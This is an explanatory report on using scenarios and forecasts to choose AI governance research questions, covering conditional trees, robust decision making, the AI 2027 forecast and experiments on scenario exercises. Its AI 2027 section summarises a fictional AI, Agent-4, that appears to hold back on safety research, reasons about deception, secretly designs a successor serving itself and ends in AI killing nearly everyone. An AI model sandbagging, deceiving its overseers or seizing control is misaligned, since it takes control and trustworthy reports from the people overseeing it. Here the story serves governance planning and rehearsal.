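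The UK scenarios overlap. GO-Science expects the real future to include elements of each, and the future could start as one scenario and turn into another. The OECD scenarios overlap less because each describes a different level of capability, but there are gaps between them. AI that could do tasks that take people two weeks would fall between Progress Slows, where tasks take hours or days, and Progress Continues, where they can take a month.

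Each detail added to a scenario, such as two American companies dominating the market, can only lower the chance that the scenario comes true exactly as written. Five detailed scenarios might have a combined probability of well under 1%.

A team could redraw the UK set in four steps:

1. Fix a date, such as the end of 2030, and classify the world by its state on that date. A future that begins like Slow Burn and ends like Take-Off then counts only once.
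2. Divide capability into bands with no gaps. In the low band, AI doesn't yet match most humans at most cognitive tasks. In the high band, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Everything else is in the middle band.
3. Split each band with a yes-or-no question about something the team studies, such as whether international safety standards cover the most capable systems.
4. Estimate the probability of each band, then the chance of a "yes" within it, and multiply.

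The probabilities below are invented.

| Capability at the end of 2030 | Probability of band | Chance of standards within band | Band with standards | Band without standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 20% | 7% | 28% |
| Middle | 45% | 30% | 13.5% | 31.5% |
| High | 20% | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The last two columns add up to 100%. The original stories can stay as illustrations, but the probabilities apply to the six cells. Augmented Growth illustrates the middle band with standards, Transformation Economy the middle band without them, and Take-Off the high band without them. Slow Burn and Open Frontier probably both belong in the low band without standards, so they would share its 28%. Two cells have no story. A team studying cooperation would want one written for the cell that combines extremely capable AI with international standards.

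Redrawing the scenarios as cells makes it harder to score importance. A researcher can imagine what people would need to know in Open Frontier, but its cell also includes Slow Burn, where existing security measures contain most harms. A team that studies misuse should split this cell again. The team also needs to decide in advance who will judge whether AI matches "most humans at most cognitive tasks", or people will still disagree about the answer in 2031.

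### Conditional trees

A team can also use probabilities without giving one to each scenario. A conditional forecast estimates the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance that a halt on AI development lasts five years if the United States and China sign one. Two people can agree on that estimate while disagreeing about whether the countries will ever sign. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a forecast without a condition doesn't help someone choose what to do. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any of her options would change that chance.

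McCaslin and colleagues used conditional forecasts to find out which questions are worth asking. A conditional tree starts with an "ultimate question" about the distant future and adds earlier events that would make the outcome more or less likely. The events most worth forecasting are those expected to most change people's answer to the ultimate question.

Suppose a team puts the chance of an international halt by 2035 at 5% and the chance of formal talks by 2028 at 20%. It thinks the chance of a halt would rise to 17% if the talks happened and fall to 2% if they didn't. Learning whether talks happened would then move the forecast by an average of $0.2 \times 12 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$ percentage points. A disaster that raised the chance of a halt to 50% would move the forecast much more if it happened. But if the disaster had only a 1% chance of happening, learning whether it happened would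 move the forecast by only about 0.9 points on average. The study's measure, called value of information, follows the same principle.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each interview lasted about an hour. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewees gave a probability, suggested events that would serve as warning signs, usually at three successive dates, and estimated how much each event would change that probability. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

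A team of question writers, which included the interviewers, turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will have done any of several kinds of serious harm to people's rights, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how it would change their forecast of extinction if it happened.

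The researchers compared 13 of their own questions with the ten AI questions that had the most participants on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than every popular question. The table shows some of the highest scores from each group. Each score is the expected share of uncertainty about extinction that answering the question would remove.

| Question topic | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
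|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI takes away many people's rights or access to services | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| A long-running bet on whether AI will pass a Turing test | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions with deadlines between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative on average, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

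This evidence is encouraging but limited. There were only eight forecasters, many of the probabilities were very low, and participants made some judgements in under a minute. The comparison was also rather easy to win, because users of forecasting sites often choose questions that interest them for their own sake. The scores also depend on how people think they would change their minds, which may not be how they actually would. The researchers suggest checking this as the first questions are settled in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the ultimate question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasts, so other people's predictions can be scored too.

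The method needs some changes before a governance team can use it to choose research, because some very informative questions can't be answered in time to help. One is whether AI will kill large numbers of people. If it does, everyone will learn a lot about the risk, but it will be too late to prepare an emergency plan. Until then, researchers can only forecast the answer. They could, however, investigate whether extinction-level pathogens are feasible, which is another of the five highest-scoring topics. So a team should keep the informative questions that research could answer before a decision, and monitor the others.

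The choice of people also matters. The superforecasters were less likely than the experts to find questions about alignment informative, but the study can't show why, because most of the experts were worried about AI and most of the superforecasters weren't. A team should therefore look for questions that would change minds on both sides. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* cautions that people often disagree because they see the world differently, so one shared list of events may leave out what matters most to some of them. The process also takes a lot of work, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two finished questions.

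### Searching for futures where a plan fails

Lempert and colleagues start with a plan and ask what would have to be true for it to fail. They designed this approach, called robust decision making, for problems of deep uncertainty, including disagreement about which outcomes are good. They think small scenario sets handle such problems badly because the choice of three or four stories is ultimately arbitrary. People also prefer plots with one dramatic event, so a set may neglect problems that build up slowly.

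Their alternative is to have a computer generate hundreds to millions of scenarios. The analyst first lists the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the possible relationships between them, and several ways of judging the results. A computer model then combines these into scenarios, each of which pairs one guess about how the world works with one strategy. People propose a strategy that looks good, the computer searches for futures where the strategy does much worse than the alternatives, and people use those failures to revise it. They repeat this until the remaining failures are few enough to describe.

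Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They rejected a series of strategies before settling on one that sets environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusts policy every year to meet them, unless the cost gets too high. It did well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, on all four of their measures of success. They then asked RAND experts to invent surprises and tested the strategy against those.

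Decision-makers consider probability only after analysts have identified the futures in which a strategy would fail. They can then ask whether those futures are likely enough to be worth guarding against, which is easier than assigning a probability to every scenario.

Nobody has a model of AI politics good enough to support a million scenarios, but a research team could apply the same idea to its own ranking. In the invented example, the emergency plan ranked first when take-off had 20% of the weight and the plan scored 10 for importance in that scenario. The team can vary both numbers, keep the other scores the same, and look for the combinations in which evaluator access ranks first.

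| Weight on take-off | Importance the plan needs in take-off to come first (maximum 10) |
|---|---|
| 10% | Can't come first |
| 20% | 7.1 |
| 30% | 5.1 |
| 40% | 4.2 |

The plan is a bad choice if take-off is very unlikely, or if take-off is moderately likely but the plan wouldn't help much. Colleagues can discuss those two conditions without agreeing on an exact probability. The team could also use a spreadsheet to vary every score at once, see which scores most often change which option ranks first, and spend its time on those.

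Robust decision making still requires some judgements about likelihood. Someone has to decide how far each number can vary before it becomes implausible. If an analyst reports that a plan fails in only 5% of the computed futures, readers may take this as a 5% chance of failure, which would be correct only if all those futures were equally likely.

### Using forecasts to choose scenarios

Sarma and colleagues want planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios deserve attention, not as estimates to optimise around. They recommend preparing for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially where little preparation exists. They also suggest naming observable triggers for reassessing a plan.

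Forecasts can help a team choose scenarios even if the exact dates are unreliable. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment much more dependable than predictions of the year AGI will arrive. They also give weight to the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models. A team could use the trends to decide how wide a range of capabilities its scenarios should cover, and treat the shift as a reason to include a scenario in which AGI arrives early. It could do both without estimating how likely any scenario is.

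The team can then sort its options by how much they depend on timing. The RAND report treats expertise in evaluating AI systems as useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, while strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon. This is close to the distinction between robust and contingent questions. Sarma and colleagues admit, however, that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, so an option can be useful in every scenario but intractable in one of them.

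Language models drafted most of the RAND report's text. The researchers directed the work, checked the citations and revised the drafts. They found references to papers that didn't exist and claims stated more confidently than in the sources. They describe the report as a synthesis of existing work, so its advice on scenarios is an argument to assess on its merits rather than the result of a new test of how planners use forecasts.

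The advice is sensible for choosing which scenarios to include, but a team still needs some threshold for "plausible", and a threshold isn't enough when several scenarios pass. For example, light regulation and a government-run race to superintelligence could both be plausible, consequential and challenging, but a team with two researchers may have to choose between a question that matters mainly in the first scenario and one that matters mainly in the second. If the two questions are about equally important and tractable, the choice depends on which scenario is more likely.

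## Several scenarios or one detailed forecast

A team that thinks one future is much more likely than the others could forecast it month by month and draw its research questions from that forecast. A single-trajectory forecast describes in detail one course of events that its authors treat as likely or representative. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025.

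### AI 2027 and its two endings

Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They call the result their best guess, but also one of many possible futures.

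The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster |
| Mid-2026 | China starts to merge its AI research into one national effort |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain has AI that codes better than the best human engineers, and much faster |
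| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is working against the company |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain |

The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and in mid-2030 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. The President forces OpenBrain's American rivals to sell the company most of their computing power, and in July 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty.

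Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point. They don't recommend either as a plan. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an admiring review, calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

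The title of *AI 2027* has confused people about when its authors expected AGI. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder, for instance, was 2030. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explains that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. In a reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, the team later put its members' medians between roughly 2028 and 2033.

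The mode and the median can easily differ by several years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 8% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2030. A team that planned only for 2027 would be preparing for a year that she thinks has a 77% chance of ending without AGI.

### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed a simpler way to plan around one path in his 2022 essay *AI Strategy Nearcasting*. Nearcasting means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Planners can then work with existing companies, laws and training methods instead of inventing future ones. In a companion essay, Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that expected to build transformative AI within about a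 year, and asked how it could make the system safe using known methods. Once a team has an answer, it can ask which likely changes to the world would alter that answer.

Karnofsky offered the assumption as a useful starting point, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to predict what would happen. So if AGI arrived late, that wouldn't refute a nearcast, but it wouldn't be much evidence about the planner's judgement either.

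### What the detail is for

Writers who have to explain how each event leads to the next may notice gaps that a summary would hide. A short scenario might mention only that outside experts test new models before deployment. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external releases as deployment. By May 2027 it has been using Agent-2 internally for months, and the British government still doesn't know. A governance researcher can then ask whether testing agreements should cover models that a company uses only internally.

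Dated claims also let people disagree in a way that events can settle. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), written by a sceptic who thought the story was "way off", makes rival predictions, including that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027. In January 2028, readers will be able to compare both forecasts with what happened.

A team can also use the story to rehearse decisions. It could pause the story in October 2027, assign people the parts of the ten committee members and give them only the evidence the committee has. Agent-4 does better at some safety research when engineers add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. Monitoring tools suggest it thinks about deception more than its work requires, but they also raise false alarms. DeepCent is two months behind. If the players can't agree whether this justifies stopping, the team has found a question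 to work on before anyone faces the real vote.

Lifland acknowledges in the AXRP interview that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks a specific hypothesis is worth working through even if it is unlikely.

### How AI 2027 has fared

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project published its first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The group estimated that AI progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the story, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

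| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

"Pace" here means speed relative to the story's schedule, not the share of predictions that came true. The story reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At a constant pace of 65%, the same progress would take about 49 months and end around May 2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so its adjusted estimate was mid-2030.

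The figure depends on how the graders average. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

One of the weakest results was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. After the story came out, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the trial made it lower its estimate of uplift in early 2025, so its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the story. The low score is therefore partly due to a starting estimate that was too high, rather than to slow progress since.

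In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of real progress to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace. Some of the increase may be due to the group dropping some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been surprisingly slow. The group also updated its forecast for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the story's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

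A single measure of speed can't show whether events are following the path the story predicted. The graders thought its early-2026 chapter, about AI automating coding, was very accurate, but they called the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. They had seen no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. For a governance team, this matters more than a few months' delay in coding ability, since much of the later plot depends on a race between two national efforts. The largest numerical error was also on a political question, public concern about AI. The survey the graders used to track it had shown no increase, although they suspect they chose a poor measure.

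Kokotajlo and colleagues are grading their own work, though they publish the calculations. The claims that matter most to the endings are also the hardest to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can yet score claims about a model's alignment as they would benchmark results. So the record so far is good evidence that the forecasters understand near-term trends in AI, but weak evidence about what would happen in a take-off. They expected this, since they describe their forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest.

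### Why one path may not be enough

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of happening regardless of the others. The chance that all ten happen is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so the story as a whole will probably not come true, even though a reader might find every step convincing.

The steps in a good scenario make each other more likely, so the whole scenario is more likely than it would be if they were independent. In AI 2027, faster AI research gives China more reason to steal a model, and the theft intensifies the race. If the first step has a 90% chance and each later step has a 97% chance once the earlier ones have happened, a ten-step scenario has a 68% chance. But some steps in AI 2027 are much less certain. Both endings begin after someone catches Agent-4 scheming, though Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would.

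A research question can matter even if only part of a detailed forecast comes true. If the forecast has ten independent steps, each 90% likely, and the question depends only on the first three, the situation it addresses has a 73% chance of arising, or more if other paths also lead there. Compounding uncertainty is a stronger objection to questions that come up late in the forecast, such as how a committee should share control of a superintelligence.

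A more serious problem is that a team that works from only one path may never think of the questions that matter on others. Since August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible way to forecast technology, but it leaves out futures where governments slow AI down, and a governance team has to study those.

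Contingency planning also requires more than one scenario. In the story, American officials in August 2027 don't know which measures they will need, so they prepare to seize rival companies' data centres, attack Chinese ones, shut down a rogue AI and negotiate an arms control treaty. A team choosing its research today doesn't know which of these will be needed either.

### Two replies

Defenders of a single path can argue that a forecast may have the wrong dates and still lead researchers to the right questions. When he introduced the story with Lifland and the others, Kokotajlo hoped it would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". His earlier forecast, from 2021, partly supports this argument. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, lists its hits and misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo foresaw American controls on chip exports to China, but expected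 them in mid-2024, and they came in late 2022. A team that had taken both its topic and its deadline from his forecast would have chosen a good topic but published its report more than a year too late. Kokotajlo also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't materialise, so not every topic would have been a good choice.

The other reply is that a scenario set can be too vague to guide anyone's work. A scenario in which "governments cooperate" suggests that verification matters, but not what to study. In the slowdown ending, diplomats compare four ways to verify a deal: spying, switching off AI chips under inspection, building monitoring devices into the chips, and using AI to detect lies. Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss how each could fail. They estimate that a country hiding 5% of its computing power could do AI research at roughly 5% of its former speed, which might be tolerable,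 but only for a while. A researcher could test that estimate. In the story, the diplomats fail to agree at this stage mainly because neither government wants to be seen giving in, so a team might also decide to work less on the devices and more on what would persuade leaders to trust those devices.

Each scenario in a set can be detailed, but detail takes time. The AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on its next major scenario, *AI 2040*. Few governance teams would have time to write four scenarios like that.

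### Five questions from AI 2027

The two approaches can be compared by taking some questions from AI 2027 and checking whether they would still be worth answering in other futures. The table uses three alternatives:

- **Progress slows.** AI remains an assistant, as in the OECD scenario of the same name.
- **Progress continues without take-off.** AI gradually learns to do most professional work on a computer, but never speeds up AI research enough to cause a sudden jump.
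- **Governments intervene early.** This follows *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. The United States and China act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), the plan involves a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries keep improving AI slowly.

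The entries are rough judgements of how much of its value each question would keep.

| Question from AI 2027 | Progress slows | Continues without take-off | Early intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should testing agreements cover models that a company uses only internally? | Some | Most | Most |
| How can companies stop a rival state from stealing their models? | Some | Most | Most |
| What evidence should make a company or government stop using a model? | Some | Most | Most |
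| How could the United States and China verify a slowdown? | Little | Some | Most |
| When should a government give one company its rivals' computing power? | Little | Little | Little |

The first three questions matter in most scenarios. In any future with very capable AI, companies have a reason to use their best models privately, and spies have a reason to steal them. Early intervention might make preventing theft even more important, because a slowdown would achieve little if a country that hadn't agreed to it could steal the best model. If progress slows, these questions matter less because the models are less dangerous.

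The last two questions depend more on the scenario. Verification is valuable mainly if governments want an agreement. The question about computing power comes from a very specific situation, in which OpenBrain has slowed down to fix its safety problems and the President wants to protect its lead over China. In *AI 2040*, several companies keep going, so the question would hardly come up.

A team that took all five questions from AI 2027 would therefore have chosen three or four of them well, even if the story turned out to be wrong about take-off. But each alternative also raises questions that the story gives little reason to ask:

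- If progress slows, how can governments keep their AI safety institutes staffed and funded after politicians lose interest?
- If progress continues without take-off, what should governments do as open-weight models become dangerous over several years? In AI 2027, the most dangerous models stay in very few hands.
- If governments intervene early, how can a ten-year slowdown survive changes of leadership? It would have to last through the American elections of 2032 and 2036. In the slowdown ending, superintelligent AI systems negotiate the treaty and build another AI to enforce it, so people never have to solve this problem.

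If the team had room for five questions, it would probably drop the one about computing power and add the one about open-weight models. The change is modest, and the exercise takes an afternoon. Choosing a different five could change the result, and questions from the 2028 chapters would do worse.

Alternative scenarios may change research deadlines more than research topics. In AI 2027, diplomats need a way to verify a deal by the time they reach December 2027. A team starting in October 2026 would have 14 months, which is probably too short to design and test monitoring devices for chips. If events moved at 70–90% of the story's pace, diplomats would reach the same point between about April 2028 and February 2029, giving the team 18 to 28 months. If governments agreed to a slowdown before then, they would need the devices sooner, but might be willing to pay many more people to build them.

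### When one path is enough

One scenario is enough if the alternatives wouldn't change what the team does. This is most likely when the decision is only a year or so away, because current trends limit how far the futures can diverge by then. A team can also reasonably specialise in one future if other groups cover the rest, or use one detailed story for a rehearsal, where the players need a definite situation to react to. A funder that supports a whole field, or a team starting a five-year project, should look at several scenarios.

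Teams can combine the two approaches by working out one path in detail and adding short alternatives at the points where it seems most likely to be wrong. AI 2027 identifies some of these points. China might not centralise its AI research, Agent-4 might not be caught, and the take-off could be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. At each point, the team can write a page about what happens instead and check which questions it would then add or drop. It should then work out in detail only the alternative that changes its agenda most.

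Groups can also divide the work. The Centre for Future Generations exchanged informal feedback with the AI 2027 project while building its own five scenarios, which include a plateau that AI 2027 lacks. A team could take detailed questions from AI 2027 and check them against the Centre's scenarios.

An alternative scenario with later dates also needs new events. When readers of *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* suggested rewriting the story for 2030, the AI 2027 team replied that it was already working on a later scenario that wouldn't be the original plot "stretched out". If the take-off came in 2032, a different American president might be in office, China might make better chips, and companies now far behind might have caught up. The team would have to ask again who would make each decision and what they would need to know.

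## What experiments show about scenario exercises

Working out a scenario in detail can help a team find research questions, but it can also make the scenario seem more likely than it is, as psychologists demonstrated in the early 1980s. There is much less evidence that scenario exercises improve decisions.

### Why detail is convincing

A scenario in which one event causes another can't be more likely than the second event alone:

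$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

A scenario in which one event, $A$, leads to another, $B$, can't be more likely than $B$ itself, because $B$ happens in every such future and might also happen for other reasons. People who judge the scenario to be more likely commit the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that professional forecasters also commit the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They asked some people to estimate the chance of an event in 1983, and others to estimate the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. They tested 245 students in April 1982 and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July. Most of those at the congress were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

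| Participants | Outcome | Estimate for outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

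All three differences were statistically significant. The exact ratios are less informative, because participants had to choose from nine fixed answers, from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more".

The causal link seems to account for much of the error. In another test, 58% of 115 students thought that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman split the two facts between two unrelated men, only 29% of another group made the equivalent mistake. They suggest that people naturally judge how likely the effect would be if the cause happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate of the chance that both are true.

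Critics reply that "probable" has several everyday meanings, so participants may have been answering a different question. This probably explains some of the errors, since people make far fewer when asked about counts instead of probabilities. But Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake when people chose between bets on rolls of a die, where the word "probable" didn't appear.

Even a small distortion can change a research ranking. In the invented example with three questions, a team's top priority would change if a gripping account of take-off led the team to raise the weight it gives take-off from 10% to 15%. The account could have this effect without containing any evidence about how likely take-off is.

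Tversky and Kahneman also warn that when two outcomes are equally probable, scenarios make the one that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than the one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A halt on AI development that two governments negotiate, verify and maintain makes a coherent story. The same halt could collapse for dozens of reasons, each improbable and hard to turn into a story. A team that writes only about success will probably overestimate its chances.

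### Probabilities that add up to too much

A related error affects whole sets of scenarios. People tend to give an outcome a higher total probability when it is unpacked into separately described parts, because the descriptions remind them of possibilities they would otherwise overlook.

Tversky and Kahneman showed that a narrower description can help people think of examples. They asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Other people were asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, and their median answer was 4.7, although this category includes every seven-letter word ending in "ing".

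Suppose a team gives an international halt a 10% chance. It then considers three separate routes to a halt (a disaster, slow diplomacy and public protest) and gives them 6%, 5% and 4%, which add up to 15%. If it still gives "no halt" 90%, the total is 105%. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves the halt at about 14%, up from 10%, because the team split only the halt into separate routes. It would do better to split "no halt" in the same way, and then ask whether the three routes to a halt included something it had missed or were just easy to picture.

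The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this problem among political experts. LeCompte's review of his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that open-minded, self-critical "foxes" consistently forecast better than "hedgehogs", who are more rigid and predict too much change. Foxes were also better at changing their minds when a result surprised them. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, they shifted their beliefs about 59% as far as their earlier forecasts implied they should, and hedgehogs only 19%.

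In scenario exercises, however, open-mindedness was a disadvantage. Experts who imagined several futures in detail tended to give them probabilities that added up to more than one, and foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. Someone who can see how almost anything might happen may find it hard to call anything unlikely. So the people a team would most want in a scenario workshop may also most need to check that their probabilities add up to one.

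Training might help. In a later forecasting tournament, forecasters received less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases worked. The scenario course covered best and worst cases, but it also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, so the result doesn't show that imagining scenarios would help on its own.

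### Confidence and framing

Schoemaker argued in *Multiple scenario development* (1993) that the conjunction fallacy could be useful. People are often overconfident, so the ranges they give for uncertain quantities are too narrow. If a scenario makes an extreme outcome seem more plausible, they may widen their ranges, and the conjunction fallacy would partly offset their overconfidence.

In Schoemaker's experiments, MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios. But he had no control group, so some of the change could have come from spending longer on the forecasts. Wider ranges also aren't necessarily better. Someone would have to check how often the true values fell inside them.

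Other researchers got the opposite result. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1996 experiment in which Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Students who read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. The two experiments may disagree because only Kuhn and Sniezek's had a control group, or because the MBA students in the other experiment knew more about their topics.

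Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report two later failures to reproduce Schoemaker's finding, one of them their own. The other, by Phadnis and colleagues, wasn't a close repeat because it measured how confident people were in a recommendation, not how wide a range they gave for a number. These results give a team little reason to expect that scenarios will cure overconfidence.

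The results are more encouraging for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same options are presented, for example as losses instead of gains. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, and an absorbing exercise may make people feel they chose well even if they did not.

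### Experts choosing real investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran the experiments that most resemble setting research priorities. They held three workshops at American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. The participants were company executives, government planners and other people who knew the region's transport.

Each expert filled in a questionnaire about the possible investments and then received one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation. In the morning, the experts discussed their scenario in groups. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. After answering the questionnaire again, they spent the afternoon comparing results from all the scenarios. They identified investments that were useful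 in most scenarios and wasteful in none, and those useful in only some. Then they answered the questionnaire a last time. A research team might use the same kind of comparison to separate robust questions from contingent ones.

Scenarios had no clear effect on overall confidence. At one workshop at an ocean port, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% before the exercise and 81.4% after they had seen all the scenarios. Yet 69.5% of individual judgements changed, counting small changes in confidence. Without a control group, it is hard to tell how many would have changed anyway when people answered the same questions again.

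The direction of the changes is more informative. The table shows judgements at the port that changed after the experts studied a single scenario.

| How the group rated the investment in its scenario | Changed judgements | Share that became more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 62.9% |
| Neither | 156 | 48.1% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31.4% |

The experts moved towards investments that suited their own scenario, even though the questionnaire asked about the next 30 years in general. The scenarios were assigned at random, so being given one was no evidence about which future would happen. The experts may have discovered new reasons for or against an investment, or they may have started to treat their scenario as a forecast. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Some of the effect could also come from experts staying consistent with votes they had just cast in front of colleagues.

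A research team could therefore have everyone score the questions in every scenario before anyone recommends what to do, rather than let one subgroup work on a single scenario all day and then rank the whole agenda.

Experts changed their judgements least when they were most certain at the start. At the port, they revised 36.5% of the judgements they had been certain about, compared with 71.3% of all judgements. Either stubbornness or knowledge could explain this, but it suggests that an exercise will have little effect on a research director who is already sure what the team should work on.

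At the third workshop, held at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between investment strategies that ranged from building specific projects to setting aside money for a type of infrastructure. After they worked with several scenarios, the share of choices going to the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, and the share going to the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. A research funder might make a similar choice by paying for the first year of three projects instead of committing to five years of one. This is sensible if the funder is likely to learn something useful during that year. However, the study measured only the experts' preferences, not whether more flexible strategies led to better results.

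### Results for whole organisations

According to Phadnis and colleagues, a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found that companies that used scenario planning grew faster, were more profitable and earned a higher return on capital. But successful companies may have more money and time for planning exercises, so the study doesn't show that scenario planning made them successful.

Other evidence is weaker or less favourable. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market led managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The case shows that a scenario can change a large decision, but a single success chosen afterwards is weak evidence of how often the method helps. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* reports a quasi-experiment,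 a comparison without full random assignment, that found no significant change in participants' perceptions of their organisation's agility.

Reviewers mostly agree that this research is thin. Frith and Tapinos (2020) write that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely shows how a particular step leads to a result. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on the method and still called for a broader evidence base. Derbyshire and colleagues describe experiments on scenario planning as extremely rare. They also count at least 23 ways of building scenarios, few of which anyone has tested, so a good result for one method may not apply to another.

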